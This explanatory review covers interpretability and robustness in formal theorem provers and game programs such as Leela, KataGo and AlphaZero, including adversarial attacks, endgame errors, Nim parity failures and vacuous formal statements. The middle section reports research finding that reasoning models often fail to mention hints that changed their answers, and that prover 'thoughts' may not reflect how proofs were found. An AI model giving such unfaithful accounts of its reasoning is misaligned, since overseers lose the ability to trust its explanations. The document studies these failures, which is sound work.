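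*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) split the activations of a general-purpose model, Gemma-2-9B, into features and used them to find the same problem in different formal languages. The score is 1 if the right match always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. Between Lean and HOL Light, the features scored 0.90 in one middle layer, compared with 0.54 for the raw activations. Some features therefore seem to respond more to the mathematics than to the notation. But a model's ability to recognise a statement is weak evidence about how it would plan a proof.

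*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to studying planning. It examines networks that learned to judge whether a conclusion follows from a set of artificial logical rules. The researchers could use a probe to tell from the activations which intermediate facts were provable, and the results were clearer in networks with more layers. This would fit a network that works forward from the given facts, deriving one new fact after another.

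There seem to be no experiments yet on formal provers comparable to the look-ahead experiments on Leela, partly for practical reasons. A chess position always has 64 squares, and a future move leaves its trace on one of them. A proof state is text of any length, and the same next step can be written in many ways. There is also no formula for whether a lemma will be useful, whereas there are formulas for material and king safety.

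These obstacles seem possible to overcome. The weights of NanoProof and Reaper-1 are public, and Wang and colleagues provide detailed logs of the search. One could start with problems like the 2020 inequality and change the assumption so that the four numbers add up to 2 and so no longer work as weights. Copying activations from the altered problem into the original, one place at a time, would show where the network stores the information that makes it choose the inequality of means. A probe could then test whether the network already represents the sum of squares before writing the tactic that introduces it.

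### Provers that explain themselves

Some provers write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which seems to make their strategies much easier to learn. *Lean-STaR* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to write a short "thought" before each tactic. For the inequality above, a thought might be that the exponents add up to 1 and so could serve as weights.

Libraries of formal proofs contain few such thoughts, so Lin, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write them. GPT-4 was bad at working out the right tactic, so they showed it the tactic a person had used and asked for a thought that would lead to it. This produced about 52,000 examples. The model they were training first learned from these examples, then went through two rounds of attempting theorems and training on its successful proofs, including the thoughts.

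A model trained only on tactics solved 29.5% of miniF2F problems with 32 attempts per problem. Training on GPT-4's thoughts as well raised this to 32.8%, and practice raised it to 34.8%. Some of the first gain may have come from the mathematical knowledge GPT-4 put into the thoughts.

The thoughts still may not reflect how the model found the proof. GPT-4 was given the answer before it wrote the thoughts the model learned from, so they were justifications after the fact. The practice rounds then rewarded only the proof, so a false thought followed by a tactic that works goes into the next round of training along with the tactic. Lin, Sun and colleagues show a case in which the thought contains a calculation error but the proof is valid because `nlinarith` does the calculation itself. Kirtania and Iyer also saw their steered models produce valid proofs after incorrect reasoning.

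A written thought can contain an error and still influence the tactic that follows. It may correctly suggest an inequality solver but get the arithmetic wrong. One could test for influence by editing the thought before the model continues, for example by replacing "use the inequality of means" with "use induction". If the tactic changes, the thought matters, and if the model writes the same tactic either way, the reason for the tactic is something other than the thought.

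Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports a similar test on general reasoning models. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions and selected the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about two fifths. The questions did not ask for formal proofs, but honest text is even less necessary for a prover, because Lean checks the proof without using the written reasoning.

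Hubert and colleagues name Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover as later systems that mix explanations in ordinary language with formal proof. It is unclear how readable such text remains as training continues. DeepSeek found that R1-Zero, a general model it trained with reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to follow and switched between languages. Reaper-1's crowded tactics are a similar problem in formal proof. In both cases, training improved what the reward measured, which did not include readability. When DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, the text became more readable but performance fell slightly.

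Another approach starts from a human explanation and requires the formal proof to follow it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* does this for Euclid's *Elements*. Each sentence of Euclid's argument must correspond to a formal step, in the same order and with the facts Euclid cites already established. Scripts can check the order and the citations. This rules out leaving the argument to a solver that may prove the result in a different way. It guarantees that the proof and the explanation match, which would make proofs much easier to learn from, but neither has to match the network's computation.

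### Is a correct proof enough?

Mathematicians disagree about how much this matters. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to AI companies' use of open problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that language models could solve major problems in many fields. But they argued that solving problems is only a means to conceptual understanding, and that producing true statements ever faster could harm the growth of new ideas.

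The view that understanding is the goal predates these systems. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce "is human understanding" (quoted in Collas, 2026). Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, makes the same point when explaining why he helped write the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement on AI and mathematics. On the practical side, Sang-il Oum of Korea's Institute for Basic Science complained to Jeong (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that people without mathematical training were submitting solutions they did not understand, often in papers that were unpleasant to read.

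Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks that these objections "will not age well". In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He writes that interpreting an AI system's proof may take many people, and that this need not be a fault.

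The comparison is imperfect. Different people understood different parts of the classification, so a reader puzzled by a step could ask someone why it was there, but nobody can ask AlphaProof why it gave the solver (1 − a)³.

Nguyen's argument is stronger where people interpret the result. Even if a checked proof is hard to read, they know from it that the theorem is true, and they have an argument to take apart and perhaps simplify. A bare announcement would give them much less.

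But a simpler proof would explain the theorem, not how the machine found the original. That is harder to work out for language models' recent solutions to major problems than for AlphaProof's proofs, because the training of these general models is only partly public. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of an argument comes from reward and how much from human writing. Publication can be slow even for a specialised system. Jim Portegies, a mathematician in Eindhoven, pointed out to Scientific American that more than a year passed between AlphaProof's Olympiad results and the publication of its methods in a journal.

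## Weaknesses that a high win rate or solve rate does not show

Self-play corrects a mistake only if the mistake turns up in practice games and affects their results. A program can therefore win nearly every game and still misjudge positions that rarely come up.

Suppose that positions of some rare kind make up a share q of the training data. The average loss that training tries to reduce is

L = q · L_rare + (1 − q) · L_common

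Suppose one in a million training positions is of a rare kind. A change to the weights that lowers the loss on those positions by 1 lowers the average loss by only 0.000001. If the same change raises the loss on common positions by 0.000002, the average loss rises, so training moves the weights the other way. If the rare positions never appear in training, the network's output on them is a by-product of what it learned from other positions.

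In self-play, the program's own choices determine which positions it trains on. If it wrongly evaluates an opening as bad, it stops playing that opening and gets few chances to correct the error. Its opponent is also a copy of itself, so both players can overlook the same threat. When that happens, neither player carries out the threat, and the result of the game does not reveal the mistake.

*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game into positions it knows. An "expert" finds a best move in every legal position. A high win rate is at most evidence that a program is a champion, and only against the opponents it has played.

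### Chess endgames with known answers

To test whether a program is an expert, researchers need positions where they know the right answer. Endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every chess position with up to seven pieces, including kings.

Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, compared Leela with the tablebases on 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. In all of them, a wrong move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake only if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss, so a slow win was fine. A strong network trained by self-play made 47,586 mistakes when it simply played the policy's top move, or about one in 435 positions. With a search of 400 simulations it made 714, about one in 29,000. These are some of the results:

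| Endgame | Positions | Mistakes, policy alone | Mistakes, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

The mistakes are more common in unusual positions. When one side has a queen and the other a rook, only 3.4% of the test positions are draws, and the policy went wrong in about 2% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. It also tended to make more mistakes at distances from checkmate that few positions share. This fits the idea that rare positions get too little training, but Haque and colleagues measured how common positions are in the tablebase, and left counting them in Leela's practice games to future work.

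Search corrects the policy quickly when the value estimates are good. In one position where they were poor, two of the player's three king moves win and the third only draws. The network gave the drawing move a value of 0.91 and the better-rated winning move 0.85, and the search took about 12,000 simulations to change its choice. Detecting the error required the tablebase, because a value of 0.91 does not look wrong by itself.

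Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran a similar test on newer versions of both programs and added some positions with five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.3% of the winning positions and 1.1% of the drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.5% and 1.7%. Leela's rates are higher than in the earlier study. Harder positions don't fully explain the increase, because Leela also made 173 mistakes with a queen against a bare king, where the earlier network had made none.

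Some of Stockfish's mistakes would surprise a human player, because people rarely miss the chance to take an opponent's last pawn. When White had a queen and a rook against a single pawn, White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the winning positions that Stockfish's network got wrong.

### Puzzles outside the practice games

Chess players have composed positions to confuse computers. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested AlphaZero on 53 of them, including variations on puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose. In a typical position, one side has far more material but can't break through a barrier of pawns, so the game is a draw. A quickly trained version of AlphaZero solved about 4% of the set with a million simulations per position. For the original Penrose position, its network predicted that White would win, while its search predicted that White would lose.

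The researchers then had AlphaZero start practice games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. It then solved 96% of the set. On a second set, of puzzles that take several moves, its solve rate rose from 12% to 76%. The rate reached 94% when the researchers also added positions from later in the solutions and made the program try more moves. So AlphaZero could learn these positions, but it had not learned them from its ordinary practice games.

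After training on a random part of the Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88% of the rest. But when it trained on one of Penrose's positions and was tested on another, it solved only 12%. It seems to have learned about particular barriers rather than barriers in general.

This remedy only works if someone already knows which positions cause trouble. Zahavy and colleagues also tried one that does not require this, a team of ten players with different styles. All ten share one network, which receives an extra input that indicates the current player. Nine of them get a bonus for placing their pieces differently from their most similar teammate. The bonus contains the factor

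1 − (d/ℓ)³

where d measures how much the two players' average piece placements differ and ℓ is a target. The factor is 0.875 when the difference is half the target, zero at the target, and negative beyond it. This encourages variety but discourages players from becoming so different that they play badly.

The tenth player, which trained without the bonus, was 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. Choosing the best player for each opening raised the lead to 50 points, although this choice relied on the results of other games from the same opening. When the players' search statistics decided whose move to use, the team solved about 9% more puzzles than the tenth player alone on a set of 200 collected by computer chess enthusiasts. It gained little or nothing on the other four puzzle sets. Often one of the players had found the solution, but the search statistics did not show which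 one.

More search does not always help. In the forgotten puzzles described earlier, the search nearly always found the sacrifice that the policy had rejected. But *Chess AI* (2021) describes a composed puzzle in which Leela missed a forced checkmate even after searching 60 million positions. Leela spent 92.5% of that search on lines after a tempting capture and 7.4% on lines after the winning check.

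### Changes that should make no difference

Researchers can also find errors without knowing the right answer. If two positions must have the same value and a program evaluates them differently, at least one of its evaluations is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested Leela this way, with 400 simulations per position, in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023).

Rotating or mirroring a chess position without pawns or castling does not change its value. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions at random and compared Leela's evaluations of the rotated and mirrored versions, on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluations differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of the positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. The researchers also took 400,000 positions from a database of real games and swapped the two sides' pieces and colours. The evaluations differed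 by more than 0.1 in only 0.07% of these positions. The two tests change the board in different ways, but the results are consistent with Leela being less reliable on positions unlike those in real games.

A strong player's evaluation should also stay about the same after it plays the move it considers best. In one position from a master game, Leela's estimate of Black's winning chances fell from 68% to zero after its own recommended move, which allowed a checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. When the researchers searched for failures among rotated positions instead of sampling at random, they found up to nine times as many. An average over random positions can therefore make a program look more reliable than it would be against someone looking for its mistakes.

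Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, added two stones to Go positions from self-play games. In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a badly placed stone may not affect the outcome. The researchers used a longer search to check that the added stones were irrelevant to the result. In 58% of the games, they could make KataGo, a leading Go program, choose a losing move when it ran 50 simulations. Amateur players confirmed that the move was obviously bad in 90% of the cases they checked.

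Doing the same in chess would be hard because almost any extra piece matters. An opponent also can't normally add stones for both sides in the middle of a game of Go. A more realistic test is to look for an opponent that wins under the ordinary rules.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player. The opponent learned much as AlphaZero does, except that it always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and trained only on its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

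The opponent learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which the opponent then surrounded and captured. It won 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move and 72% against KataGo with ten million. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games.

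KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Self-play could easily preserve this error, because a player that wrongly judges rings to be safe won't try to capture its opponent's.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the weakness inside the network. They compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which determined whether the ring was closed. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of them differed strongly in layer 26. The same groups changed when KataGo's developers later trained it on ring positions. Inspecting the network helped to locate the fault, but the researchers knew which positions to compare only because the trained opponent had already found the weakness.

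Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the KataGo developers' extra training, which started a few tenths of a percent of practice games from ring positions. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, in case the convolutional network's focus on nearby points was to blame. The table shows how often a newly trained attacker won when the defended program used 65,536 simulations per move:

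| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Extra practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds against trained attackers | 42% |
| Transformer trained by self-play | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the earlier attackers when it searched enough. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 simulations but only 4% when it used 4,096. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring. A person can easily learn to handle all of these variations, but the networks had to learn them more or less one at a time.

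Since changing the type of network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness. Leela's networks also learn from self-play games, so chess programs could have similar weaknesses. The experiments do not show that they do, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

### Nim and the parity rule

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To work out who can win from any position, players can write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column contains an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, the player to move can win.

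Here is a position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Three columns are odd, so the player to move can win by making them even. Flipping the digits of 9 in those three columns does this. It turns 1001 into 0010, which is 2, so the winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. Flipping the same digits in any other heap would make it larger, so no other move wins. The opponent's next move must change a heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make the columns even again.

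The AlphaZero-style program that Zhou and Riis trained fails in this position. Its policy gives a 97.4% probability to taking eight counters, which lets the opponent win by removing the heap of three. The search does not correct the error. The published percentages imply that the search tried the winning move once in 65,536 simulations and about nine times in four million.

Zhou and Riis trained the program on boards with five, six and seven heaps. With seven heaps, it kept getting stronger against its own earlier versions for about 420 rounds of training. But its policy was hardly better than chance at finding the best move, and its value output correctly identified who was winning only about half the time. The value output was right in over 60% of positions with six heaps and about 90% with five.

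Even the 90% is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "win" would do just as well. On the five-heap board, whatever the sizes of the first four heaps, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes every column even, which means the player to move is losing. The player to move is winning in the other 90% of positions.

This kind of rule is hard for a network because part of the position reveals almost nothing about the whole. If you cover the heap of nine in the example, you can't tell from the other heaps whether the position is won or lost, because that depends on whether the hidden heap contains exactly two counters. In chess, someone who can see most of the board can usually guess reasonably well who is winning.

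Two further experiments support this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table that stores each position separately, the program became about twice as accurate at finding the best move with five heaps. They also tried a version of Nim in which each player may take counters only from certain heaps, so parity no longer matters. The network learned the best strategy of this version within ten rounds.

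A network can represent the parity rule, at least for small boards. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a network that plays Nim perfectly with weights that were not trained on games. The difficulty is in learning such weights. According to *NIM*, a web demonstration of Riis's later work, also showing the network the previous position helps. The network can then learn to respond to the opponent's last move instead of working out the parity of the whole board.

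*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports a similar failure in Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and try to avoid the poisoned corner. On square bars, which have a simple winning strategy based on symmetry, AlphaZero made the right choice on every winning turn in the recorded games. On bars of 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 squares, it agreed with perfect play only 60.9% and 47.4% of the time.

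Parity matters in some chess endgames, especially when neither side wants to move and the players have to count their spare moves. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that works like a small game of Nim. Leela's policy gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. But its value output correctly rated the position after the winning move at about 90%, and the search found the winning move almost immediately. In Nim with seven heaps, the value output is no help, so the search cannot correct the policy.

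Looking at the outputs would have revealed some of these problems. On the starting position with seven heaps, the policy is almost uniform and the values are close to zero, which shows even without the parity rule that the network has no useful preference. In the five-heap example, the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and the error is noticeable only to someone who knows the rule.

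### Valid proofs that miss the point

A formal prover has no opponent to exploit its blind spots, but it can prove something other than what people wanted. Suppose a translator tries to state the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime, and writes this:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

The arrow should be another "and". As written, p has to be prime only if it is larger than n, so the prover can finish the proof by choosing p = 0, which is never larger than n. The proof is valid, so Lean accepts it, but it proves nothing about twin primes.

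A statement can also have assumptions that contradict each other:

```
theorem decreasing (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, f (n + 1) < f n) : f 0 = 7
```

The assumption h requires each value of f to be smaller than the one before. But the values are natural numbers, so they can't keep falling forever. If f(0) were 7, for example, they would have to drop below zero within eight steps. No such function exists, and one can prove anything from an impossible assumption, including that f(0) is 8. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. It could easily result from a translation error, because the assumption would be reasonable if the values could be negative.

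AlphaProof's attempts to disprove statements would not reveal that this theorem's assumptions contradict each other. To disprove the theorem, AlphaProof would have to find a decreasing function that meets the assumptions and for which f(0) is not 7, but no decreasing function meets them. A better test is to have the prover try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone. If it fails, that is weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent, and a single example that satisfies all of them would prove it.

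In a test, such statements inflate the solve rate, so people have to check them. Hubert and colleagues, for example, used a corrected version of miniF2F to evaluate AlphaProof.

The checking software can also be at fault, as NanoProof's interface and Lean's kernel were. Rechecking finished proofs with separate software catches some of these faults. Lean can also list the axioms a proof depends on, which reveals any gaps the prover filled with a placeholder. The vacuous theorem above would pass all these checks, because its proof is valid.

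These faults lie in the statement or the checker, so inspecting the prover's network would not reveal any of them, though reading the proof might. A proof of the vacuous theorem can derive a contradiction from h without using the claim that f(0) is 7. This may be hard to spot in a long machine-written proof, but one can replace the conclusion with `False` and run Lean again. If the proof still works, the assumptions are contradictory.
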